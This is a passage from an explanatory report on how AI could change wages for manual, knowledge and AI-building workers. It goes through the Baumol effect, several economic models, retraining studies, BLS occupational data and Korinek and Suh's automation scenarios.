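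Kording and Marinescu argue that the elasticity is low because physical limits cap how much better control can add to physical work. Better control makes an excavator waste fewer movements, but even perfect control can't make it move more earth than its bucket and engine allow. They also point out that computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at their peak, although computing power grew enormously. In a 2024 American survey, people who used generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, which came to 1.4 percent across all workers.

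The excavator argument is convincing for work on physical objects. The productivity figures are less convincing, since gains from a new technology can be small just because firms have only begun to use it.

The elasticity may also fall as AI spreads, because customers make the easy substitutions first. A bank can replace most branch visits with an app, but software can't repair the roofs of the branches that remain, however cheap it gets. An elasticity measured during a small change could therefore be too high for a large one, in which case Epoch AI's figures would understate the eventual split in wages.

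### The Baumol effect

Economists often explain the same result through prices. The Baumol effect, named after the American economist William Baumol, is the tendency of productivity growth in some work to raise pay and prices in work whose productivity hardly grows. His paper *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divides the economy into activities where output per hour keeps growing and activities where it hardly can. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer is free to reduce them. In teaching or live music, customers are buying the labour itself. A half-hour quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, however advanced the economy is.

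Air conditioners also need repairs, which makes them a useful example. Suppose labour is the only cost and everyone earns the same hourly wage.

| | Before | After factory productivity quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $20 | $40 |
| New air conditioner | 20 hours, $400 | 5 hours, $200 |
| Repair | 5 hours, $100 | 5 hours, $200 |

The repairer works no faster than before, but the repair now costs as much as a new machine. Repair firms have to pay $40 because their workers could otherwise take factory jobs. The price of a repair relative to a new machine would rise fourfold at any wage, as long as repairers and factory workers earn the same.

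Danco (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*. Danco writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In the essay, technicians who can earn $150 an hour installing cooling systems for data centres won't repair home air conditioners for less. Apprentices who would have become plumbers choose cooling work instead, so plumbing gets more expensive too. Even dog walkers eventually charge more, and customers pay because the country has become richer.

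In the two-group model, the price of manual work relative to knowledge work also rises, from 1 to 3.2 when s is 0.6, but for a different reason. Customers compete for a fixed number of manual workers, which pushes manual pay above knowledge workers' pay. In Baumol's model, workers can move between activities, so employers in stagnant activities have to match the pay in growing ones. Because all wages rise together, his model can't explain why manual pay would rise while office pay falls.

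The main objection to applying the Baumol effect to AI is that AI may replace knowledge workers. The factory workers in the example earn more because factories still need them and each one produces more. If AI replaces knowledge workers, their pay falls and repair firms have no higher office wage to match. Former office workers may instead apply for repair jobs and accept less pay than current repairers. In the two-group model with one unit of AI, the manual workers' entire gain depends on nobody changing groups.

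Danco recognises part of this problem, writing that the effect requires growth in total output and job opportunities. Danco expects cheaper AI to create many new jobs, as cheaper computing did. If those jobs are open to people and pay well, employers of manual workers will have to compete with them. If AI also does the new work, the argument fails.

Barriers between occupations also have opposite effects on manual pay in the two accounts. Baumol wrote that costs in stagnant activities must rise unless their labour markets could be "sealed off" and wages held constant, which he thought most unlikely. In his model, a barrier would keep repairers' pay low by preventing them from leaving for better jobs, whereas in the two-group model it keeps their pay high by preventing office workers from joining them. If AI lowers office pay, a licence that takes four years to earn could therefore protect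 electricians, but cleaners would have little protection.

Krishan Guha of the research firm Evercore ISI expects manual workers to gain somewhat overall from office layoffs, according to Futurism. Some would suffer because displaced office workers would compete with them or could no longer afford their services, while those with distinct skills would in effect complement AI.

Higher prices can also reduce demand for manual work. Baumol observed that some stagnant activities, such as handmade furniture and fine restaurants, become luxuries or disappear as their costs rise. A homeowner can't easily go without a working toilet but can repaint the house less often. Plumbers can therefore raise prices with less risk of losing customers than decorators can.

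Danco expects the Baumol effect in professional jobs too, if the law requires a person to approve what AI produces. A radiologist's signature could then be as scarce as a plumber's time, and the radiologist's pay could rise until the law changes.

### Workers who build AI

The two-group model treats AI as something that simply appears, but people have to build it. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, include this work and divide workers into three groups:

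- Substitutable workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as routine coding, translation and customer service.
- Complementary workers can build AI but are also useful elsewhere. They include software architects and some engineers.
- Final-goods workers neither build AI nor compete with it. Jackson and Kanik's examples include nurses, doctors, teachers and managers.

Substitutable workers again can't earn more than the price of AI, and they earn exactly that price while employers use both workers and AI. That price depends on the wages of the people who build AI. Complementary workers earn what AI companies will pay them, and other employers have to match it. Final-goods workers together earn a fixed share of GDP.

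In the simplest version, only complementary workers build AI. If one of them can build enough AI to replace four substitutable workers, they earn four times as much as a substitutable worker. If they earned less, AI companies could profit by hiring more of them and selling more AI. This would raise their pay and lower the price of AI until they again earned four times as much.

The table shows how pay changes when the three groups are equally large and equally important in production. AI productivity is the number of substitutable workers that one complementary worker's AI can replace. Nobody uses AI when this number is below 1.

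| AI productivity | GDP | Substitutable workers' pay | Complementary workers' pay | Final-goods workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4% | −31% | +39% | +4% |
| 4 | +16% | −54% | +86% | +16% |
| 6 | +27% | −64% | +117% | +27% |

A large fall in office pay doesn't guarantee a large rise in manual pay. When AI productivity is 2, workers AI can replace lose about two and a half times as much income as the economy gains. Nurses earn only 4 percent more, because AI that is just slightly cheaper than the people it replaces adds little to output.

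Substitutable workers do somewhat better if AI companies need them too, for example to test and deploy systems. When AI production depends equally on substitutable and complementary workers, the pay of substitutable workers falls by 45 percent before AI has replaced all of them outside the AI industry. After that, their pay grows in line with GDP, but it returns to its starting level only after AI productivity rises another sixfold. If AI can also do their work inside the AI industry, the pay gap between them and complementary workers keeps growing.

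In this model, substitutable workers who retrain as complementary workers (builders) earn more, but the pay ratio between the two groups stays the same while AI is replacing workers. More builders mean more AI, which lowers its price. The pay of the remaining substitutable workers falls with that price, and builders' pay falls by the same proportion.

Jackson and Kanik derive the widening gap between substitutable and complementary workers from the way AI is produced, and this result doesn't depend on the exact formula for the rest of the economy. The result for nurses does depend on that formula. Final-goods pay follows GDP because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between the main inputs to 1. With the same elasticity, manual pay and output both rose by 41 percent in the two-group model. Jackson and Kanik acknowledge that final-goods pay would no longer follow GDP if the elasticity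 were different. If it were below 1, nurses' pay could grow faster than GDP.

The model also divides workers differently from the popular claim. It puts managers and doctors in the same group as nurses, so their pay rises too. Electricians are in that group as well, unless they work on data centres and so help to produce AI. The large gains for complementary workers depend on labour being the main input AI companies need. Jackson and Kanik note that if chips, energy or land are the scarce inputs, part of the gain goes to the owners of those inputs instead.

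A monopolist would charge more for AI than competing companies would, so firms would adopt it more slowly. Substitutable workers would then lose less, but GDP and the pay of nurses and other final-goods workers would also grow less.

### The assumptions of the tax model

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* uses cognitive and manual labour to study which kinds of capital a government should tax. Output comes from both kinds of labour, AI, and traditional capital such as machines and buildings. Three assumptions determine relative pay:

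- More traditional capital raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay.
- More AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay.
- More workers of one kind lower that group's relative pay.

The tax model assumes that AI lowers the cognitive premium, so it provides no independent evidence of this, though the paper cites supporting research on European regions. In the two-group model, the premium falls because AI counts as knowledge labour, which is also an assumption, though a more specific one. The tax model doesn't specify whether AI helps cognitive workers or replaces them, so their pay could rise, stagnate or fall in absolute terms.

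The paper does derive its tax results, using a planner who chooses how much each group works and consumes but must ensure that members of one group don't prefer to pass as the other. If cognitive workers earn more and the planner transfers some of their income to manual workers, a cognitive worker might work less and earn only a manual worker's income to avoid contributing. More AI raises manual pay relative to cognitive pay, so a cognitive worker would have to work longer to earn that income. This makes passing as a manual worker less attractive, so the planner should subsidise AI and tax traditional capital.

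The result reverses if manual workers are the ones tempted to pass as cognitive workers. More AI then makes it easier for them to pass, so the planner should tax AI and subsidise both traditional capital and manual work. A universal basic income doesn't change the direction of these results.

The paper describes the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. That doesn't match its equations, in which the tax on AI applies when manual workers are tempted to imitate cognitive ones. The model also fixes the number of people in each group, so it can't show how many cognitive workers would retrain or how much that would lower manual pay.

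## What happens when office workers retrain for trades and nursing

In the two-group model, one unit of AI raises the manual wage from 0.50 to 0.83 and cuts the knowledge wage from 0.50 to 0.26. A knowledge worker who could switch to manual work would then earn about three times as much. But each person who switches adds to the supply of manual workers and lowers their pay, an effect economists call crowding. The more office workers can move into these jobs, the less of their wage gain electricians, carers and nurses would keep.

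### Crowding in the two-group model

The table keeps the earlier assumptions of a 0.6 elasticity of substitution and one unit each of manual workers, knowledge workers and AI. It assumes newcomers are as good at manual work as the people already doing it.

| Knowledge workers who switch | Output | Manual wage | Knowledge wage | All workers' pay | AI owner's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
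| None | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 1.41 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 1.47 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.09 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If a quarter of knowledge workers switch, the manual wage drops from 0.83 to 0.65 and the knowledge wage recovers from 0.26 to 0.37. Those who stay in knowledge work gain because they have fewer competitors. Once half have switched, both wages are back at 0.50 and nobody has a reason to move. Output is then 50% higher than before AI, but workers together earn the same as they did before, and the owner of the AI receives the whole increase.

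Whatever the elasticity, people keep switching until the economy has equal amounts of manual and knowledge work, at which point both wages are 0.50. But manual workers lose more from newcomers when the elasticity is low. With an elasticity of 2, the manual wage falls only from 0.60 to 0.55 when a quarter of knowledge workers switch.

A second unit of AI draws the remaining knowledge workers into manual work, and pay stays at 0.50. After that, nobody is left to switch, so further AI makes manual work scarcer relative to knowledge work and pay rises again. With four units of AI, everyone earns 0.83.

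The gap therefore lasts only if something keeps people out of manual work or makes newcomers worse at it. Suppose a former office worker does 60 percent as much manual work as an experienced tradesperson and earns 60 percent as much. About 35 percent of knowledge workers then switch before it stops being worthwhile. Experienced manual workers end up earning 0.64, while the newcomers and the remaining office workers each earn 0.38. In this case, crowding removes slightly more than half of the manual workers' gain.

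### What it takes to become an electrician, a plumber or a nurse

The official American figures in the table give an idea of how high the barriers are. The table draws on three occupational profiles from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Electricians*, *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* and *Registered Nurses*. The May 2025 pay of plumbers and nurses comes from the agency's summary pages for construction and healthcare.

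| | Electrician | Plumber | Registered nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median annual pay, May 2025 | $63,190 | $63,800 | $97,550 |
| Usual training | Paid apprenticeship of 4 or 5 years | Paid apprenticeship of 4 or 5 years | Degree, typically 4 years, with supervised clinical practice |
| Licence | Exam in most states | Exam in most states, often after 2 to 5 years' experience | Approved programme and exam in every state |
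| Physical demands | Loads of up to 50 pounds, heights, cramped spaces | Heavy materials, ladders, tight spaces | Lifting patients, long periods standing, often night shifts |
| Projected openings a year | 72,700 | 44,000 | 189,100 |

The median for all American workers was $50,980, so all three occupations pay well. Whether they pay enough to attract office workers depends on the office job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the median worker in business and financial occupations earned $39.74 an hour in May 2025, compared with $30.38 for electricians. Business pay would have to fall by 24 percent, or electricians' pay rise by 31 percent, for the two to be equal. But customer service representatives earned an average of $46,590 a year and would already gain from qualifying as electricians.

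The cost of training makes the difference larger. Suppose an apprentice electrician earns $40,000 a year (an invented figure) for four years and then earns the median for electricians. A customer service representative who retrained would give up about $26,000 during the apprenticeship and recover it less than two years after qualifying. A human resources specialist earning the median of about $76,000 would never recover the loss, because qualified electricians earn less than that. If AI cut the specialist's pay to $50,000, the apprenticeship would cost $40,000 in lost pay and pay for itself three years after it ended. Someone who started at 30 would then have decades of higher pay ahead, while someone who started at 58 would not break even until 65, and only if they could still do the physical work.

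Clerks and customer service staff would probably be the first office workers to move into the trades in large numbers. Professionals would follow only after their pay fell a lot.

A small share of office workers would be enough to enlarge a trade considerably. American employers had 10.5 million workers in business and financial occupations in May 2025 and about 757,000 electricians. If one in a hundred of the business workers became electricians, the trade would grow by 14 percent. They would also fill every projected opening for almost a year and a half, leaving none for school leavers. Apprentices need an employer or a sponsor, such as a union or a contractors' association, to take them on, and this limits how fast the trade can grow. But the limit is weak, because contractors have good reason to hire apprentices while work is plentiful.

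Retraining as a nurse is more tightly limited, because nursing schools can't take everyone who has reason to switch. Nurses already earn more than most office workers, and people with a degree in another subject can take an accelerated programme, so many have reason to switch even without AI. In *Schools of Nursing See Enrollment Increases Across Most Program Levels* (2026), the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN) reports from its survey that enrolment in entry-level bachelor's programmes rose 7.6 percent in a year to 283,303 in autumn 2025, while applications to them rose 17.1 percent.

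| Year | Qualified applications that nursing schools turned away |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 65,766 |
| 2024 | 80,162 |
| 2025 | 93,176 |

The first figure comes from AACN and the second from the Wisconsin Center for Nursing's *Nursing School Enrollment on the Rise*, which reproduces AACN's data. Both are counts of applications, and one person may apply to several schools and get into one of them, so the number of people who didn't get a place is smaller. The figures are not evidence that AI caused the increase.

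Nursing schools turn applicants away mainly because they lack clinical placements, teachers and classrooms. AACN's *Nursing Faculty Shortage Fact Sheet* puts the vacancy rate for full-time teaching posts at 7.2 percent and cites research finding that the share of nursing teachers aged 65 or over doubled between 2017 and 2024, to 34 percent. A professor with a master's degree earns $82,762 on average, while median pay for nurses in advanced clinical roles is $134,920.

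If displaced office workers apply to nursing schools that are already full, the queue gets longer but the number of new nurses hardly changes, so the extra applicants do little to hold down nurses' pay. Higher clinical pay could even worsen the shortage of teachers by drawing them back to hospitals. Nurses' pay is therefore better protected than electricians' pay for as long as schools can't expand.

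Many manual jobs have no such protection. People can learn to be home health and personal care aides, or construction labourers and helpers, on the job. Aides earned a median of $35,800, and construction labourers and helpers earned $46,680. Aides are the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million workers. A bookkeeper who loses a job and needs an income next month is more likely to take one of these jobs than to start a four-year apprenticeship. Competition from former office workers could therefore hold down pay for aides and labourers while pay for nurses and licensed tradespeople grows faster. The two-group model can't show this split within manual work.

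### Where nursing is exposed to AI

Nursing is only partly protected from AI. Registered nurses keep records, read test results, write care plans and teach patients to manage an illness at home, and AI could do a good deal of this work. Some nurses work as consultants or administrators and never treat patients.

Most nursing work still has to be done at the bedside. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered nurses*, a profile from its survey of job requirements, reports that employers routinely allowed 1.1 percent of nurses to telework in 2025. About 93 percent had to stoop, crouch or kneel, and 79 percent had to talk with patients or other people outside their organisation every few minutes.

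If AI takes over record-keeping, each nurse can look after more patients, and the effect on pay depends on how much more care patients, insurers and governments will buy. AI advice could also let less qualified staff do more. Licensed practical nurses, who provide basic care, earned a median of $64,400 in May 2025, about a third less than registered nurses. A hospital with good diagnostic software might give them some of the registered nurses' work if state rules allowed it. Registered nurses could lose work this way even if they were protected from competition with displaced accountants.

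### What happened to people who retrained

Evidence on adults who change occupations comes largely from programs under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main American law that funds job training and help finding work. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who took occupational training under the act with similar people who received only job-search help. The later version of the study covers 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024.

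Before 2020, training raised the earnings of people from AI-exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter relative to the comparison group. In 2022 to 2024, the gain was about $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year. Hyman and colleagues attribute this mainly to workers moving into occupations less exposed to AI and, to a lesser extent, to training in skills that complement AI. The first version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training.

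This supports the idea that leaving exposed work can raise earnings, but there are several reasons not to apply the $12,000 to an accountant who wants to become a plumber. According to a Harvard Gazette (2025) interview about the study, the most common exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. The least exposed were movers, packagers and drivers of industrial trucks. The trainees also chose training rather than being randomly assigned to it, so they may have been more determined, or had more savings, than people who only wanted help with a job search.

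The comparison also doesn't measure whether trainees got back to their old pay. If someone loses a $50,000 job and takes a $42,000 job after training, but would have earned $30,000 without it, training raises their pay by $12,000. They still earn $8,000 less than before.

The first version of the study found that the gains came from the most recent years, when employers were shortest of workers and perhaps more willing to hire people with an unusual background. A wave of office layoffs would create different conditions. Hyman and colleagues measured the gain when a modest number of people were retraining, and it could shrink quickly as more people switch. In the two-group model, the first person to switch gains 0.57, someone who switches after a quarter of the others gains 0.28, and someone who switches after half of them gains nothing.

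Jacobs and Canedy, in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are more pessimistic about the same law. They analysed over 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023 and scored each outcome by how far wages recovered and whether the new job involved less routine work. Participants rarely moved to work that was less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Most of the successes came from higher wages in similar work. They suspect that some of these wages would have recovered without retraining, because people tend to seek help when their earnings are unusually low.

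The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jacobs and Canedy have far more records than Hyman and colleagues have periods of occupational training, so their records probably include many people who got advice but no new trade. The studies also measure exposure differently. A payroll clerk who becomes a packer is less exposed to AI but may do work that is just as routine. Hyman and colleagues can better measure what training adds because they have a comparison group. Jacobs and Canedy's results better show what most people do after losing a job, which is to look for something similar.

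### A model with many skills

People tend to stay in their field partly because their skills are worth less elsewhere. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) includes this in a model of the whole American labour market. Each worker in the model has five skills (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal) rather than belonging to a knowledge or manual group. Each of the 93 occupations is a set of tasks, and every task requires a level of each skill, from 1 to 7.

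A worker who falls short of a requirement is less productive:

productivity in a task = general ability × e^(−0.044 × shortfall²)

General ability rises with all five skills, especially mathematical and social skills. The shortfall in a skill is the number of points by which it is below what the task requires. If several skills fall short, their squared shortfalls are added together. A shortfall of one point reduces output by about 4 percent, and a shortfall of three points reduces it by a third. Having more skill than a task requires does not reduce output.

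In the model, AI can automate a task, simplify it, or augment workers so that everyone does the task faster. The table uses the formula to show the effect of simplification when AI lowers one requirement by a point, the most common change in Althoff and Reichardt's main scenario.

| Shortfall before AI | Productivity before, compared with a fully qualified worker | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
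| 3 points | 67% | 84% | 25% |
| 2 points | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 1 point | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| None | 100% | 100% | None |

Simplifying a job helps the people who were furthest from being able to do it, and some of them now find it worthwhile to enter the occupation. It doesn't help people who could already do the job.

Workers in the model choose an occupation every year from age 25 to 64. They consider the pay, how pleasant the job is, what they would learn there and what it costs to switch. They learn by doing tasks somewhat above their level, so they learn less in a job that AI has made easy.

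In the model, changing occupation has a one-time cost equivalent to 29 percent of that year's pay. This is a low barrier, because at the rate workers discount the future, a permanent raise of about 8 percent is enough to make up for it for a young worker. The cost is the same for every move, so becoming a nurse costs a bookkeeper no more than becoming an auditor. A bookkeeper who lacks the right skills will earn less in the new job, but the model leaves out licensing, four-year courses and the shortage of places at nursing schools.

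Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, recording their test scores, jobs and wages. They asked several language models to rate how AI could affect 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers 25 percent of their time on average and can do 22 percent of tasks by itself. Where it replaces people, it cuts the cost of the task by 27 percent, a figure from earlier research.

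### Lower inequality, and perhaps higher pay

In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent in the long run, and the 90-10 wage ratio falls by 24 percent. This ratio is the wage of a worker who earns more than 90 percent of others divided by the wage of one who earns more than only 10 percent. If the two earned $60 and $15 an hour, the ratio would fall from 4 to about 3. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress and by 33 percent with rapid progress.

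Acting alone, augmentation raises average wages by 22 percent and automation by 8 percent, while simplification lowers them by 3 percent because people learn less at work. But simplification accounts for the whole fall in inequality, which would rise slightly without it. Low-paid workers gain the most, and the highest-paid gain almost nothing.

The rise in average wages is much less certain than the fall in inequality. In the main version, every worker uses AI, and employers lose no output by introducing it. Althoff and Reichardt also ran a version in which employers lose some of each worker's output, for example through training and reorganisation. They used surveys of who used AI at work in 2024 to estimate this loss at 28 percent for the workers who learn most slowly and 22 percent for those who learn fastest. Average wages then rise by only 0.3 percent, although the 90-10 ratio still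 falls by 15 percent. Because the average barely rises while the gap narrows, some better-paid workers must earn less than they would have without AI.

The truth probably lies between the two versions. Costs estimated from 2024 are likely too high for later years, because tools will improve and firms will learn to use them. Althoff and Reichardt regard these results as conservative. But free and universal adoption is unrealistic.

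Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep most of theirs. Someone with one more point of verbal skill gains less from AI, by the equivalent of 0.8 percent of pay. Engineering, mechanics and architecture gain value relative to other college subjects, while law, political science and philosophy lose it. These differences are small next to an average gain of 28 percent, so a philosophy graduate in the moderate scenario would still expect to be better off, though by less than a mechanic.

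### Why growing occupations often lose relative pay

The model's results support part of the popular claim. Total pay, meaning employment multiplied by average wages, rises by about 50 percent in construction and in building cleaning and maintenance. It falls in office and administrative work and in business and financial occupations. But wages often don't do well in the occupations that grow.

Engineering and architecture are among the occupations where employment grows most and average pay falls most, because simpler work attracts more competitors. The newcomers are also less skilled on average, which lowers the occupation's average pay even if nobody takes a cut.

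Building cleaning and maintenance, by contrast, has the largest rise in average pay, even though its employment falls. Simplification probably opens better jobs, which used to require more skill, to people who would otherwise have cleaned buildings. This is the reverse of crowding, because workers leave the occupation and employers have to pay more to keep those who remain.

People mostly move out of manual work if AI mainly simplifies office jobs, and into it if AI mainly does those jobs outright. Telemarketers are an extreme case of AI doing the job outright, since it can do all 12 of their tasks. Their occupational group shrinks sharply, and those who leave have to find other work. For management analysts, simplification draws in almost as many people as automation pushes out, so employment in their group falls by only 3 percent. Their pay stays flat, while average pay elsewhere rises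 by more than a quarter.

The model groups nurses with doctors and other health practitioners. Employment in this group grows by 11 percent and pay by 27 percent, about as much as the average worker's pay. If licensing laws kept less qualified people out of these jobs, employment would probably grow by less and pay by more.

Althoff and Reichardt compare this prediction with the experience of radiologists, whose departments adopted AI early. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of radiologists grew by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for all workers, while their pay grew by 30 percent, compared with 37 percent for all workers. This fits the pattern of a growing occupation losing relative pay. But radiology is a single, hand-picked occupation, and much of the period came before the kind of AI in the model.

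Job advertisements provide a broader test of whether AI is simplifying work. Althoff and Reichardt measured the expertise required in advertisements using Autor and Thompson's method, which is based on specialist vocabulary. Before 2022, required expertise followed the same trend in the occupations they expected AI to simplify as in others. By early 2026, it had fallen behind by 0.4 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of predicted simplification. This is fairly good evidence that employers now ask for less expertise in these jobs, but it doesn't establish that less expert people are getting them. In the previous version of the paper, Althoff and Reichardt (2025) found that total pay had begun to shift towards the occupations their model predicted would gain, with about 8 percent of the predicted long-run change visible by mid-2025.

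The model is less reliable on where displaced workers would go. Its workers change occupation too often, with 86 percent staying in the same one each year compared with 90 percent in American survey data. Its predictions of which occupations workers move to are reasonable for 22 broad groups, where their correlation with actual moves is 0.56, but poor for detailed occupations, where it is only 0.20. The model could therefore correctly predict that clerks leave office work but be wrong about whether they become electricians or cleaners. It also has no unemployment, so a clerk whose job disappears always has another by the following year.

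## How wages change as automation spreads

The two-group model compares pay before and after a single addition of AI. In practice, AI takes over tasks gradually, and automating the first tasks can move wages in a different direction from automating the last. Two models track wages throughout this process, and in both, wages can rise and then fall. Both models assume that workers are interchangeable and earn the same wage, so they cover the level of pay but not the gap between office workers and electricians. A newer model from September 2026 has separate wages for two groups of workers.

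### The point at which labour stops being scarce

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task people can do.) Walking on two legs over uneven ground is easy for people but takes a machine far more computing power than adding up numbers in a spreadsheet. In the paper's main model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing power, and this limit rises as computing improves. Some manual tasks may therefore be among the last that machines take over, though the model doesn't separate manual from cognitive work.

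The model also has no new tasks for people to move into. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job such as writing prompts for AI only recombines small tasks that already existed, like reading a text and judging it. The absence of new tasks makes the model less favourable to workers than models in which technology creates new kinds of work.

Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Capital includes computers as well as other machines and buildings. In an automated task, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labour. As long as labour is scarce:

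output: Y = [a^(1−r) × K^r + (1−a)^(1−r) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

wage = [(1 − a) × Y ÷ L]^(1/s)

Here s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Korinek and Suh assume is below 1. Automation raises output, because employers can use capital in more tasks, but it also shrinks the share of tasks left to people, so workers crowd into fewer of them. As in Restrepo's formula, the wage rises only while output grows by a larger percentage than the human share of tasks shrinks.

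The table applies the formulas with an elasticity of 0.5. The first three columns of results assume equal amounts of capital and labour.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Return on capital | Wage | Wage with four times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.60 | 0.16 | 1.44 | 1.68 |
| 40% | 1.92 | 0.59 | 1.33 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| 70% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
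| 80% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automating the first quarter of tasks raises output by 60 percent and cuts the human share of tasks by 25 percent, so the wage rises to (0.75 × 1.60)², or 1.44 times its starting level. The wage peaks when machines can do about 29 percent of tasks. It then falls because each newly automated task adds less to output, as the same capital is spread over more tasks, and removes a larger percentage of the tasks left to workers.

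At 50 percent, labour stops being scarce. Each automated task now has as much capital as each human task has labour, so an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. The general threshold is:

share of tasks at which labour stops being scarce = K ÷ (K + L)

Beyond a threshold level of automation, some people work alongside machines on tasks that machines can also do, and the wage equals the return on capital. Further automation then changes neither output nor pay. The threshold depends only on the amount of capital per worker, not on how well one task can replace another.

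The fall can be much steeper than in this table. With ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise to almost seven times their starting level, peaking when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent. As in Autor and Thompson's model of a single occupation, pay would rise for a long time before falling, so workers would have little warning.

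### The race with capital accumulation

With four times the capital, shown in the last column of the table, the wage peaks later and higher, and labour stays scarce until machines can do 80 percent of tasks. Automation also encourages people to invest, because it raises the return on capital. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation.

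They first work out what happens in the long run if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so it never reaches zero. With the parameters from their simulations, the formulas give these results.

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
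| 18% | None |
| More than 18% | Wages fall to the return on capital |

Faster automation raises wage growth up to an automation rate of 9 percent, because capital is plentiful and automation lets employers use more of it. Above that rate, investment can't keep up with automation.

The 2 percent in the first row is close to what rich countries have experienced over the past century, but rates such as 10 or 18 percent are far higher. They are possible because the model assumes that in a fully automated economy each unit of capital produces half its value in output every year, which lets the capital stock grow by 18 percent a year. If each unit produced 30 percent of its value instead, the best pace of automation for wages would be 4 percent a year, and wages would collapse at any pace above 8 percent.

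Korinek and Suh then simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Human-only tasks shrink by 1% a year | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
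| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but many hard ones remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 5-year and 20-year figures come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and with machines doing 60.8 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh chose these starting values, rather than measuring them, so that workers would begin with 66 percent of national income. If capital stayed at 4.6 units per worker, wages in the model would peak when machines did about 58 percent of tasks. The simulations start past that point, so any further rise in wages depends on investment.

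The burst of automation is the scenario closest to the popular claim, since Korinek and Suh give AI rapidly automating cognitive jobs as an example of it. With their parameters, the wage drops about 64 percent, from 1.40 to 0.50. Everyone's pay falls, even for people whose tasks no machine can do, because displaced workers can move freely into those tasks.

Wages recover once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. If machines can do 95 percent of tasks, capital per worker has to exceed 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 units. Reaching that level from 4.6 units takes roughly eight years if capital grows by 18 percent a year. But American capital input grew by only 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, according to Kording and Marinescu, and at that rate the same increase would take about 42 years. The recovery around year 9 is therefore best read as an illustration of the mechanism, because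 its timing depends on an investment boom with no precedent in recent American data.

Wages can also fall before they rise when capital suits only certain tasks, as AI chips do. Korinek and Suh consider this case alongside their main model, in which owners can move capital from one task to another at once. When a large block of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, the chips for it don't exist yet, so people keep doing the work. As companies build the chips, wages fall because every new chip competes directly with workers. Once chips have replaced everyone in those tasks, additional chips only make the remaining human work more productive, and wages rise again. A boom in AI data centres could therefore depress wages at first, while a similar boom in factories or hospitals would not.

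Slower automation would also protect wages. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would start slowing automation around year 14, and wages would then keep rising exponentially. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had.

All this assumes identical workers. In another variant, each worker can do tasks only up to a certain complexity. Workers whose tasks can all be done by machines earn no more than a machine would cost, while the rest share the remaining tasks and their wages can keep rising. Who gains therefore depends on the complexity of the tasks a worker can do. An electrician would gain only if wiring an old house is hard for machines in the same sense as the most difficult desk work.

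### Land and other inputs that cannot grow

In the business-as-usual scenario wages rise for ever, but not if production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh add such an input, which receives 10 percent of national income, and keep automation at the same slow pace. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25.

Because the supply of land and minerals is fixed, each additional machine has less of them to work with, and the return on capital falls until saving more is no longer worthwhile. Automation continues anyway and eventually overtakes the capital stock, even though there are always tasks that only people can do.

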